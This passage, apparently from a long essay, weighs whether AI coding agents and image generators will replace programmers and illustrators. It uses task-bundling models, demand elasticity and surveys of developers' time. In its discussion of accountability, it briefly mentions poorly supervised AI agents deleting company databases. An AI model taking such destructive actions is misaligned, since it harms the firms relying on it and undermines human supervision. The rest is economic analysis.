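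They give a different reason for delivery. AI is currently so unreliable that a company would risk its existence by shipping critical code that nobody had fully tested or understood. If AI became reliable, societies could still choose to keep people responsible through professional norms, liability law and regulation. Engineers would then keep control while AI did the work, as crane operators do with cranes.

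In *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, Dave Thomas (2025), one of the programmers behind the 2001 Agile Manifesto, compares AI coding with the "waterfall" projects of earlier decades, in which each stage handed a more detailed specification to the next. People could not say accurately what they wanted, and small misunderstandings grew at every stage. In a 1995 survey, almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and within budget. Thomas thinks the successful teams quietly ignored plainly wrong instructions and talked to one another. An AI that builds whatever the client describes would remove the people who did this.

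The comparison with waterfall development fits a company that gives an agent a long specification and accepts whatever comes back. It fits less well when a client tries a first version after ten minutes and asks for changes, because waterfall clients often had to wait until the end to see anything. Thomas replies that people often run what AI gives them without understanding what it does, so they may not notice what needs changing.

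Programmers have a slogan for this argument. *Writing Code Was Never The Bottleneck* blames delays on code review, mentoring, testing, debugging and coordination, and argues that AI makes code easier to produce but harder to verify. Charity Majors, chief technology officer of the software company Honeycomb, thinks AI took on code generation first because it was the easiest problem to solve. She is quoted in LeadDev's *Writing code was never the bottleneck!* (2025), where Tarak Bach Hamba of Aikido Security also complains that developers mostly wait for infrastructure, approvals and needless procedures.

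### Fewer workers for the same output

The slogan may be right about output, but jobs could still be lost. An employer that wants no more software than before can use the saved hours to cut staff, as with the hypothetical team of ten. In the example where coding is 30 per cent of the work, it would need 76 programmers instead of 100. One reader objected under Thomas's essay that companies now need fewer engineers to produce the same results.

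Delays protect jobs even less than hours of work do, because waiting for an approval slows a project down without giving a programmer anything to do. In the Tailscale example, if the reviewer spends only 20 minutes reading the change and it sits in a queue for the rest of the five hours, it still arrives only 27 minutes sooner. But the labour falls from 50 minutes to 23, so a company with a fixed amount of work would need less than half as many people.

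The effect on jobs also depends on who works at the bottleneck. If the same people write and review code, they can use the time they save on writing to review. If a company employs different people for each task, a long queue for review makes the reviewers more valuable and gives the company little reason to keep all the writers.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that cheaper software will lead people to buy much more of it, which will probably raise demand for engineers. The sandwich does not establish this separate claim about customers, but the arithmetic makes it easier to believe. If coding is 30 per cent of the job and becomes five times as fast, sales have to grow by only 32 per cent to keep everyone employed, compared with tenfold if AI automates 90 per cent of the job.

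### Whether the shares stay fixed

The formula also treats the time for everything else as fixed. Brooks gave a reason to doubt this when he recommended prototypes to attack the essential difficulty. If clients learn what they want by trying prototypes, a tool that builds one in an hour speeds up their decisions as well as the coding.

If 20 of the 70 hours of other work are spent finding out what to build, and quick prototypes halve that time, the total falls from 76 hours to 66 and the speed-up rises from 1.32 to 1.52. This exceeds 1.43, the maximum speed-up when only coding gets faster.

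Better tools have removed bottlenecks outside coding before. *Against essential and accidental complexity*, a 2020 essay, describes how Microsoft's tools for combining changes to Windows 2000 were so poor that a team of 1,400 developers could merge at most 100 changes on a good day. Later tools made merging much faster. Brooks had concluded that each kind of tool he knew had little left to offer, but the essay finds large gains since then in almost all of them, from programming languages to automated testing.

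The same essay makes a deeper objection, that Brooks could not know how much difficulty is accidental without counting the projects nobody attempted because the tools made them too laborious. It describes querying a vast store of performance data, a task that would have seemed absurd in 1986, and doubts that even 1 per cent of the task's complexity was essential. If only 1 per cent was essential, perfect tools could speed the task up a hundredfold. *Let's talk about LLMs* doubts that even a doubling is left in many fields. Two experienced programmers can disagree this much because the line between essential and accidental work depends on which tools and projects they have in mind.

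Agents may be opening up projects that were previously impractical. *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?* is by a programmer who took up AI reluctantly and has since used it for projects that had seemed out of reach a couple of years earlier. A formula that calculates the speedup of existing work doesn't count these projects.

Defenders of the "wrong problem" view can answer that the shares may also move the other way. A client given ten prototypes has ten things to compare, and when building is easy, companies are tempted to start projects that somebody then has to maintain. Narayanan expects the outer layers to expand for this reason. But if they expand because companies are building more, the tools created the extra work by making code easier to produce, so they are hardly irrelevant to it.

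### Tools that reach the essential part

Brooks's limit applies only to tools that don't do the essential work. He was writing about languages, faster machines and systems of fixed rules, none of which could decide what a program should do. The agents that built the music program at Anthropic wrote their own specification from a one-sentence request that included neither a method nor a detailed description of the problem. That is more than Brooks and Parnas expected of automatic programming.

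But Brooks said automatic programming did work for tasks such as sorting, where a few numbers describe the problem and experts already know many ways to solve it. Music programs are much more complicated, but their usual features are described all over the internet. One company's payroll, with its old agreements and special cases, is a harder test because no model has been trained on a description of it.

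The line between work that tools can and cannot take over has already moved. Brooks counted design among the hard parts that tools could not remove, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it in the middle layer, which AI has compressed. O'Reilly's *The Real Problem with Software Development*, an earlier version of the argument from the time of Claude 2, doubted that a model limited to 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time could manage the structure of a large system. The essay conceded that a model would probably write a million-line program one day, but insisted that somebody would still have to tell it what to do. Agents have since written a web browser and a compiler, so critics now rely much more on the argument that somebody must direct the model.

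Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, since they expect people to keep moving to harder decisions. But they don't show how many people it will take to make those decisions. Having ten times as many people rarely makes a company's decisions ten times better, and one manager could choose a direction for a hundred agents. Their comparison with cranes has the same weakness, because a crane needs an operator but lifts what used to take a gang of labourers.

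Of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, the one about accountability depends least on what AI can do, because the law can require a responsible person or company however good the models become. This protects workers only as long as employers and governments insist on real supervision, which competitors may try to avoid paying for. Poorly supervised agents have deleted company databases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such cases are rare and that the publicity makes other firms more careful. They also call the lack of data on careless use of AI for high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in researchers' knowledge.

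## The case that it depends on whether the task can be separated from the job

Several economists expect AI's effect on programmers and illustrators to depend on what ties the automated task to the rest of the job, whereas the replacement and "wrong problem" views each give one answer for all of them. If handing the task to a machine causes delays, mistakes or disputes about who is to blame, the worker keeps it and uses AI to do it faster.

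### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task alone, leaving a person only the other. The outcome depends on the cost of splitting the two tasks, which is low in a weak bundle and high in a strong one.

In a simplified version of the firm's choice, a task takes h hours at an hourly wage w, and AI makes the worker s times as fast. Keeping the task in the job costs w × h / s. Giving it to a machine costs m for the machine plus c for splitting the job, so the firm splits the job if

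`m + c < w × h / s`

Suppose a worker paid $50 an hour has a ten-hour job, and AI help cuts six of those hours to two, which cost $100. If a machine could do that part alone for $5, splitting it off would save the firm money as long as handing it over cost less than $95. The firm would split the job if the handover took a ten-minute briefing, at about $8, but not if it took two hours of explaining, checking and clearing up misunderstandings, at $100.

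In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why separating a task from a job can be expensive. First, firms often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. Wu visited a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. Routine calls could turn delicate without warning, and a manager said of switching between AI and people, "The coordination cost would be too high." Second, doing one task can make a person better at the next, as when a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan more accurately. Third, if a person signs a document that AI drafted and it turns out to be wrong, it is hard to separate their contributions, and clients and regulators want someone to hold liable.

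Garicano expects workers in strong bundles to keep most of the revenue, because they still sell the whole service. In weak bundles, the human role narrows and workers' share of the revenue falls. But Garicano and colleagues find that machines start to displace labour there only once demand is so inelastic that lower prices no longer bring in many extra sales.

Silicon Continent illustrates the difference with accounting. A 2013 study put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94 per cent, yet the United States still has 1.6 million of them, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 per cent growth by 2034. The bureau projects a 6 per cent fall for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who record transactions but don't sign audits. Travel agents had a weak bundle, since customers could easily book flights without them. Their employment is more than 60 per cent below its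 peak around 2000, while average weekly pay at travel agencies has risen from 87 to 99 per cent of the private-sector average. Garicano attributes the rise to the harder work the remaining agents took on, such as planning elaborate trips, but some of it may have occurred because the lowest-paid agents left.

A strong bundle keeps somebody in the job, but it doesn't determine how many people do it. In the ten-hour example, labour falls to six hours if the job stays whole and to four if it is split. Even if the job stays whole, the employer needs fewer people unless it sells more.

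### When the quality of one task affects the rest

AI can also make the remaining work more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume that the qualities of the tasks in a job multiply:

`Q = q1 × q2 × ... × qn`

The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Under this assumption, one bad task spoils the whole product, so a payment system with unreliable bookkeeping is bad even if its screens are excellent.

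Suppose a worker divides 12 hours equally among three tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Output is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Now a machine takes over one task at a quality of 3, which is worse than the worker managed. The worker can spend six hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 3 × 6 × 6 = 108. Giving a second task to an equally good machine would leave output at 3 × 3 × 12 = 108, so the firm would gain nothing from it. The value of automating one task therefore depends on which others the firm has already automated. (The example exaggerates the gain, since the tenth hour on a task rarely adds as much as the first.)

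Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while machines take over part of their job, and that exposure measures that add up risk task by task overstate job losses. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, so adoption can come in jumps even if AI improves smoothly.

The argument assumes that the worker keeps all 12 hours. An employer satisfied with 64 could use a machine of quality 4 for one task, leave four hours for each of the other two and pay for only eight hours. So the mechanism protects workers only where buyers will pay for better work. It fits some software, where a weak step can hold back everything else. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that code changes rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent.

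*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) adds that a firm may automate a step that people do better than AI if AI already does the steps around it, because a person can then check only the final result of the whole sequence. The gains are smaller when the steps that suit AI are scattered through the job.

Earlier forms of AI reduced demand for particular tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured tasks' exposure to AI from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. In their model, workers can offset some of the loss by moving their effort to less exposed tasks, but only if their job includes such tasks.

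### Whether the machine takes the hard part or the easy part

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that pay depends on which tasks disappear. They rank tasks by difficulty and assume that a worker can do a task only if their expertise at least matches its difficulty, so a job is open only to people who can do its hardest remaining task.

Suppose workers' expertise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a job has three tasks that require expertise of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Workers must be able to do all three, so only a fifth qualify. If a machine takes over the hardest task, half of all workers qualify, so more people enter the job and pay falls. If it takes over the easiest task, still only a fifth qualify, but each of them produces more and can earn more.

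Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018:

| | Tasks lost to computers | Tasks that remained | Employment | Typical real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Basic bookkeeping | Problem-solving and decisions | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | Checking specifications, computing prices | Counting, weighing and stocking | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

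They found the same pattern across 303 occupations, counting a task as more expert when its description uses rarer and more specialised words. Pay and employment tended to move in opposite directions.

The pay result is easier to explain than the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Removing easy tasks from a job doesn't disqualify anyone who can do the hard ones, so the threshold alone can't explain the loss of half a million jobs. Businesses may have needed only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson's model rules this out by assuming elastic demand, but they acknowledge it as a plausible alternative.

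For programmers, the predicted effect on pay depends on whether writing code is the expert part of the job. If it is, coding agents let people who understand a business but can't program do the work, and pay falls. If Brooks was right that the hard part is deciding what a program should do, pay rises for those who can do it. People with the same job title may also fare differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) gives the example of two lawyers. When AI takes over document processing, the one who specialised in it loses and the one who is better with clients gains.

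### Senior jobs that absorb junior work

A firm can protect a senior job and eliminate the junior one beneath it. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) assumes that a job's wage reflects its most expert task. Giving easy tasks to a senior worker therefore wastes expensive time, but if someone else does them, that person has to reconstruct what the senior worker already knows. Firms weigh these two drawbacks when they decide which tasks belong in which job.

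Suppose a senior programmer costs $100 an hour and a junior $40, and a task takes either of them five hours. The senior would cost $500. The junior would cost $340, which is $200 for the work and $140 for an hour of both programmers' time while the senior explains the task, so the firm gives it to the junior. If AI lets the senior finish it in an hour, the senior's cost falls to $100 and the firm no longer needs the junior for it. The senior's knowledge of the system makes the senior job a strong bundle, but it also makes it cheaper to do the task without the junior.

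The software industry has many jobs of this kind. A Financial Times article from April 2026, summarised in That AI Thing's *weekend ai reads for 2026-04-17* (2026), counts contractor and junior jobs as weak bundles because they mostly involve writing code to a specification. Garicano also accepts that junior careers are being disrupted. This does further harm later, because today's seniors learned their systems as juniors, and each firm has an incentive to leave the training to others.

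Firms can also combine the remaining tasks in new ways. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could ask its radiologists to oversee the AI as well as advise other doctors, or it could hire a separate specialist to monitor the AI. This choice determines which skills the hospital pays for, but a study that holds job boundaries fixed would miss it.

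### How much more people buy

The effect on employment also depends on how demand responds. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas identifies the elasticity of consumer demand and the number of tasks in the job as the two deciding factors.

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by 30 per cent, and the price falls by the same proportion. If the demand elasticity is e, sales grow to 0.7^(−e) of their old level. Each unit needs 0.7 as much labour, so employment becomes

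`0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e)`

| Demand elasticity | Sales compared with before | Employment compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 1.20 |

The calculation assumes that labour is the only cost, that competition makes sellers pass the whole saving on to customers, that wages and quality stay the same, and that the elasticity is constant over a large fall in price. If labour is only half the price, the price falls by 15 per cent, and the elasticity has to be about 2.2 to keep everyone employed. If the seller keeps the saving as profit, sales don't grow and employment falls to 0.70 of its original level.

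It also assumes that the extra units need as much human labour as the others, which stops being true once machines can produce the extra units alone.

### Four pieces of work

Producing stock illustrations, such as a handshake in front of a skyline, is a very weak bundle of tasks. The buyer chooses a picture from a catalogue, never talks to the illustrator and can see at a glance whether it will do. Drawing is nearly the whole job, so the illustrator has little other work to focus on once a machine does the drawing. Websites may use many more pictures if they become cheaper, but the machine can make those too.

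Work on a comic series is harder to split. The characters have to look the same on every page, and the artist decides on layout, expressions and pacing together. One confusing page can lose the reader, so poor work on one task lowers the value of the others. The tasks are tightly bundled for someone who writes and draws alone. But American publishers have long divided comics among a writer, a penciller, an inker, a colourist and a letterer, so some of the tasks must be easy to hand off. An artist who can colour a page with AI may no longer need the colourist, much as the senior programmer no longer needs the junior.

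A café owner who needs a small website with a menu, opening hours and a booking form can describe it in a paragraph and check most of it in a browser, so the bundle is weak. If coding was the expert part, Autor and Thompson's model predicts that people who can't program will enter the trade and push down pay, and some owners will build their own sites. A web designer can still sell advice on what the café needs, and help when bookings stop arriving. The bundle is stronger if the site stores card details, because a hidden fault could cost the café far more than the site did.

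A bank's payment system has all three of Garicano's sources of strength. A fault in one part may first appear as a duplicate payment somewhere else, so investigations are hard to divide in advance. People who have worked on one part are better at checking the others, and the bank is liable for mistakes. Its senior engineers have a strong bundle, while a junior on the same team who writes functions to their specification has a much weaker one. But the bank needs only one payment system. It might order more features if they became cheaper, but even with a strong bundle, a 30 per cent saving in labour would cut the team by 16 per cent at a demand elasticity of 0.5.

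### What the three positions predict

The table sets out what each position implies, taking the "wrong problem" view in its bottleneck form.

| | Replacement | Wrong problem | Depends on separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished output | Rises steeply as agents deliver whole products | Rises much less than the amount of code or the number of pictures | Rises most where AI can complete a product without handoffs |
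| Junior hiring | Falls first | Stays roughly level, because writing code was not the constraint | Falls where juniors carry out specified tasks |
| Senior hiring | Falls later, as AI takes over judgement | Holds or rises, especially for people who review and decide | Holds or rises in strong bundles if demand is elastic enough |
| Freelance commissions | Fall for nearly all kinds of work | Hold where clients need help working out what they want | Fall for single, easily specified pieces and hold for long, connected projects |

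A fall in junior hiring would count against the "wrong problem" view, but it would be consistent with both the replacement view and the view that the outcome depends on whether the task can be separated from the job. If the replacement view is right, senior jobs will also decline within a few years. On the separability view, they will decline only where the cost of splitting them falls or customers stop buying more.

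Freelance work can test the two views without waiting to see whether senior employees lose their jobs. If AI replaces workers, most illustrators should eventually lose work. If the effect depends on whether the task can be separated from the job, stock illustrators should lose work while comic artists who use the same drawing skills keep theirs. But an early difference could also arise just because AI learned to draw single pictures first, so it would support the separation view only if it persisted after generators could keep characters consistent.

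### Whether anyone can recognise a strong bundle in advance

An economist can always explain a job's survival afterwards by saying that its tasks were strongly bundled. Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), points out that the number of radiologists is growing although nobody has identified a task at which they beat AI. Narayanan suspects that the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks is incomplete, and that people find it plausible mainly for jobs they don't know well.

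Commentators disagree about writing. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* lists a writer among the workers whose tasks AI is starting to do on its own. In *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, on Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith counts his own job as a strong bundle because AI is not yet good at writing. But that doesn't show that writing is hard to separate from the research and proofreading around it. If "strong" comes to mean only that AI hasn't taken the job yet, the theory can't predict which jobs AI will take.

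Garicano concedes that there is a lack of good research on which bundles will survive, according to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a talk summary from Markus' Academy.

Supporters can still measure how hard it is to separate a task from a job before AI arrives. If firms already send the task to outside contractors, it must be fairly easy to separate. Researchers can also count how many questions people doing different tasks ask each other, and check who is legally responsible for the result. By these measures, stock illustration was a weak bundle long before image generators existed. The theory would be wrong if stock illustrators did better than payment engineers.

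But a bundle that is strong now may weaken. Garicano said in the talk that the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation. He said that if coordination gets easier, AI can take over more tasks and leave reduced jobs that many people could do. AI may itself make coordination easier, since an agent that can read all of a company's code, fault reports and messages needs less explanation than a new contractor. In *Endogenous Task Bundling*, Gans finds that such a tool can redraw the boundaries between jobs without automating any task.

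A strong bundle may eventually favour AI over human workers. The Hangzhou company kept people on routine calls because AI couldn't handle the delicate ones. If AI learns to handle both, the costs of coordinating between AI and people become a reason to give AI the whole call. Garicano calls the level of ability at which AI can work alone the autonomy threshold. The threshold is higher for messier jobs, but AI can still reach it.

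British Progress's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* replies that employment disappears only if AI both performs each task better and solves the problems that led firms to hire people. Garicano makes a similar argument about authority. A building contract may set a completion date without settling what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Somebody has to decide, and the others accept the decision partly because a manager can be sued or fired for it. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire this authority, but the courts, licences and company registers that give it to people took centuries to build.

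Liability could keep a job's tasks together no matter how good the models become, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about accountability. But a bank might need only one engineer to answer for a payment system that twenty used to work on.

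## Which parts of the work take the time, and which parts the tools do

All three positions depend on how programmers and designers spend their working hours. Using several methods, researchers have found that developers spend anywhere from about a tenth of the week to more than half of it coding. The figures vary mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as coding.

### How developers spend the week

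*Today was a Good Day*, one of the most detailed surveys, comes from Microsoft. Meyer, Barr and colleagues gathered 5,971 responses from the company's developers about what made a workday good and how they had spent their time. Thomas Zimmermann, who worked on the study, said in a Microsoft Research podcast (2019) that developers spent about half the day on development and the other half on meetings, emails and similar work. They wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 minutes on a bad one.

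Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) report a similar survey in *Time Warp*, from June and July 2024, before coding agents reached the mass market. They invited 6,000 Microsoft developers in India and the United States, and 484 gave complete answers. Each developer listed the hours they had spent on sixteen activities over the last five workdays, and the share of an ideal week they would give to each. Meetings and other communication took about 12 per cent of the actual week, coding 11 per cent, debugging 9 per cent, designing systems 6 per cent and reviewing colleagues' code 5 per cent.

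These figures are probably medians. They add up to only 43 per cent, and to fill the remaining 57, the other eleven activities would each have to take about as long as code review, but some took far less. If so, the average share for coding was probably above 11 per cent, because a few developers who coded all week would raise the average but not the median. Only 8 per cent of the invited developers answered the survey, and it may have been run in an unusual month, since Microsoft was in the middle of a security push that could have left less time for new code.

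### Why the estimates differ

Kumar and colleagues counted only new features as coding, and put debugging, writing tests and restructuring old code in separate categories. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on supplying coding agents with a company's internal knowledge, cites coding shares of 11 to 16 per cent from surveys with similarly narrow categories, and more than 60 per cent for a definition that includes debugging and restructuring.

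Records from programmers' editors are consistent with the narrow surveys. According to the *Global Code Time Report*, the median developer codes for 55 minutes on a Wednesday and 46 on a Friday. But an editor cannot record time spent thinking about a program at a whiteboard. In the survey for *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (2021), a study of developers' video diaries, 69 per cent said they coded for more than an hour a day, and 80 per cent said they spent more than an hour on related work such as debugging and testing.

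| Source | What it counts | Time spent coding |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Code Time Report* | Activity in the editor | 46 to 55 minutes a day, or 10 to 11 per cent of eight hours |
| Kumar and colleagues | New features only, from developers' own reports | 11 per cent of the week |
| Microsoft Research | Writing code, from developers' own reports | 66 to 96 minutes a day, or 14 to 20 per cent of eight hours |
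| *Knowledge Activation* | Coding, debugging and restructuring | More than 60 per cent |

If tools did all of this work instantly, the whole job would be 1.12 times as fast if the work takes 11 per cent of the week, and 2.5 times as fast if it takes 60 per cent. Both shares could be right for the same programmer, depending on which tasks are counted. The narrower count, 11 per cent, suits line completion, which mostly saves typing. Agents also run the program, look for faults and write tests, so the 11 per cent figure leaves out much of what they do and can't show that they save little time.

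*Knowledge Activation* cites a 2025 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in which nearly nine in ten developers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and one in five said it saved them eight hours or more. If coding takes 11 per cent of a 40-hour week, that is 4.4 hours, so developers who report saving eight hours must code much more than that, save time on other work too, or overestimate their savings.

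### How much of the time AI could shorten

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, took a different approach and estimated the time that American workers spend on nearly 18,000 tasks. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, in which workers report how often they do each task. O*NET doesn't record how long a task takes each time, so the researchers had a language model compare the tasks in each job two at a time and pick the longer one. They then calculated durations that followed this ranking as far as possible and filled a seven-hour working day:

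`sum over all tasks of (times per day × hours each time) = 7`

A ten-minute task that comes up six times a day therefore counts for as much as a daily task that takes an hour. As a check, 11 software developers ranked the tasks in their own occupation by length. The calculated ranking agreed with their combined ranking about as well as a typical developer's own ranking did.

In most occupations, AI looks less important when work is measured in hours instead of tasks. Language models could help with 44 per cent of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but these take only 16 per cent of the therapist's time. For computer programmers, the share of work they could help with rises from 70 per cent of tasks to 91 per cent of hours, and for web developers it rises from 84 to 98 per cent. This counts against the "wrong problem" view, since it implies that the tools could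 help with nearly all of a programmer's working time. Web administrators fit the view better. Their share falls from 77 to 60 per cent because they spend much of their time planning and working with other people.

A task is exposed, roughly, if AI could save more than half the time it takes. If AI exactly halved the time for every exposed task, 91 per cent exposure would mean that 100 hours of work shrank to 54.5, rather than 9. The estimates also depend on official lists of duties, which may leave out much of the waiting, interruption and informal questioning in a real week. O*NET lists computer programmers separately from software developers, who do more of the design.

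There is little evidence on how long graphic and product designers spend on each part of their work. The closest equivalent to the Microsoft surveys is Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), which surveyed 1,433 creative workers in April 2026. But Adobe asked them where they used AI, and acknowledges that it has no data on how they divide their time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' exposure figures are not much help either, because they cover language models, not image generators. So nobody has a reliable number to put into the speed-up formula for designers.

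### What people use the tools for in software

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies what people ask Claude to do. Bhati reports that in February 2026, computing and mathematics accounted for about 35 per cent of conversations on Claude's website and nearly half of the requests made through other companies' software. In 49 per cent of the jobs in Anthropic's sample, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36 per cent in January 2025. But when Anthropic adjusted for how effectively Claude covered the work, software developers appeared less affected than in a simple count of tasks. Bhati attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks developers delegate.

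The 35 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with a nationally representative survey of American workers. The companies' classifiers use the text of a conversation, usually without the user's occupation, so they tend to assign it to a task with a general name. For example, they put more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations under editing documents, although only 2.4 per cent of workers have an occupation that lists this task. Designing computer systems is another catch-all category, so some of Claude's computing conversations may come from people in other occupations, such as accountants fixing a spreadsheet.

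In their own survey, Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did regularly and which ones they used AI for. Workers in computer-related occupations were among the heaviest users. In most occupations and tasks, however, fewer than half of the workers used AI, so many people still do nearly identical work without it.

A count of conversations about computing also doesn't distinguish a programmer who wants a function written from one who wants help deciding what to build. Some indirect evidence suggests that use extends well beyond writing code. Google's 2025 survey of about 5,000 people in software development, cited in *Knowledge Activation*, found that they worked with AI tools for a median of two hours a day, more than twice the coding time in the *Global Code Time Report*. Some of those two hours must go to reading, testing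 or planning, but the figure doesn't show how much, and planning matters most to the "wrong problem" view.

### What creative workers use the tools for

Adobe sells Photoshop and AI image tools, so it benefits if creative workers appear to thrive with AI. Its survey is still useful because it covered tasks separately, and AI use varied widely between them.

| Task | Group surveyed in the US | Share using AI for it |
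|---|---|---|
| Removing distracting background elements | Photography professionals | 57.6 per cent |
| Combining several images | Photography professionals | 50.0 per cent |
| Adding visual effects | Video creators | 48.6 per cent |
| Retouching colour and tone | Photography professionals | 45.1 per cent |
| Reviewing work with collaborators | All creative professionals | 24.1 per cent |
| Filming | Video professionals | 13.3 per cent |
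| Setting up cameras and lights | Photography professionals | 8.1 per cent |

People do much of their work with the tools at the finishing stage, after the creative decisions are made, and use them far less to review work with others. This fits the claim that the tools leave judgement and coordination to people. Brainstorming fits the claim less well, because nearly 82 per cent of American creative professionals rated AI as highly capable of helping with it, and Schön thought that designers discover what they are making at this stage.

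Designers can also use AI in brainstorming to find out which ideas are too obvious to sell. One creative director told Adobe that the team comes up with its own ideas, then gives the client's brief to an AI. "If [the AI] comes up with any of our ideas we start over," the director said.

Adobe concludes that work has shifted towards choosing between options, directing, dealing with clients and taking responsibility for the result. This may be true, but it is an interpretation of interviews, without data on how people spend their time. A designer who saves an hour by using AI to remove backgrounds may spend it with a client or on another photograph.

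Adobe's figures on hiring are weaker still. It counted about 10,500 American job postings for creative professionals in September 2025 and 11,300 in April 2026, a rise of 8 per cent. The 2025 postings came from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but the 2026 postings came from the data company Revelio Labs because Indeed had changed its policy. The change of source could account for the whole rise, and for some of the increase from 10 to 15 per cent in the share of postings where employers asked for AI skills. Neither count includes freelance commissions, and several people told Adobe they were getting fewer social media jobs because clients now generated the pictures themselves.

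### Using AI for other people's work

The tools can also change who does a task. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI study from July, classified more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from American users whose occupations were known. About 62 per cent concerned general work such as emails and scheduling, 22 per cent concerned the user's own occupation, and 17 per cent concerned another occupation.

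Designers crossed these boundaries most. About 35 per cent of their messages were about other occupations' tasks, mainly marketing and engineering. These made up 75 per cent of their messages about specialised work, which implies that only about 12 per cent of all their messages were about design. Among engineers, 18.5 per cent of messages were about other occupations' tasks. Engineering tasks made up 7.4 per cent of messages from people outside engineering, while design tasks made up only 1.7 per cent of messages from people outside design.

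Designers may generate pictures with other products, so the low figures for design don't show that AI is bad at it. The study also covers agents poorly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, produces 99.8 per cent of the AI text and code that OpenAI staff generate with the company's tools. A sample of chat messages from a company like that would miss nearly all of its programming.

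In September, OpenAI's economists published a second study, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), on whether people keep doing these unfamiliar tasks. 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news agency, gives the main figures. The study followed about 6,200 workers from April to July 2026. Tasks from other occupations that a worker had already tried rose from 13.1 to 25.9 per cent of the group's AI use. Part of this rise may be automatic, because workers had had more time to try such tasks by July.

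Comparing workers is more informative. Of those who used AI for a particular task from another occupation in one month, 23.6 per cent used it for that task again the next month, compared with 8.4 per cent of similar workers who hadn't used it that way in the first month. Even this doesn't prove that AI created the habit, because a designer in a three-person firm may have been writing the advertisements and fixing the website for years. Typical users did show slightly more crossover in workplaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts (18.9 per cent) than in those with over a hundred (16.3 per cent).

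If the habit is new, it weakens one version of the "wrong problem" argument. Critics blame much of the delay in software on waiting for other people, and a marketer who fixes a web page with ChatGPT no longer waits for a developer. The habit fits the separability view better, since the task has moved into another job instead of disappearing. This still hurts a developer who made a living from small fixes, though Chin and Richmond say specialists may remain critical for expert judgement and review.

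### What workers would rather hand over

The ideal weeks that developers described to Kumar and colleagues give some support to the complaint that the tools take the pleasant part of the job. Developers wanted to spend about 20 per cent of the week coding, nearly twice the actual share, and 15 per cent designing systems instead of 6. They wanted less time in meetings and less work on support tickets, security rules and task lists. Line completion therefore took over part of the coding they wanted to do more of, and did not address the time they spent in meetings.

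Newer tools match these wishes somewhat better. Developers also wanted to spend less time debugging, which agents can do for them. Chatbots can write some of people's emails, and Chin and Richmond found that many people use ChatGPT for this. Agents still leave programmers with more code to review, but developers told Kumar and colleagues that they wanted to spend more time on reviews. In 2024 they mostly meant reviews of colleagues' code, and they may feel differently about reviewing an agent's.

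It is also unclear how much these preferences matter in practice. Developers who were very satisfied with their week missed their ideal split of time by an average of 4.7 percentage points per activity, compared with 10.4 for those who were very dissatisfied. But developers who spent ten percentage points more of the week on coding, relative to their ideal, rated their productivity only 0.06 points higher on a five-point scale. A serious failure in the company's systems can also cause both the gap and the dissatisfaction, because it leaves less time for coding and makes people miserable for other reasons.

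Creative workers complain about losing ownership of their work as well as enjoyment of it. A graphic designer told Adobe that posters made with AI looked good but felt like cheating: "It's not mine." A creative director has responded to AI by drawing more, having entered the trade to draw. Both can choose when to use AI, but employees with a fixed deadline may not have that choice.

### What programmers regard as the core of their work

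For *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work*, researchers publishing with Germany's Weizenbaum Institute asked people in three professions which parts of their work AI could not take over. They held 14 interviews in Germany between May 2023 and March 2024, seven of them about programming. In December 2023 they also surveyed programmers, scientists and coaches in the United States and Europe who used AI every week.

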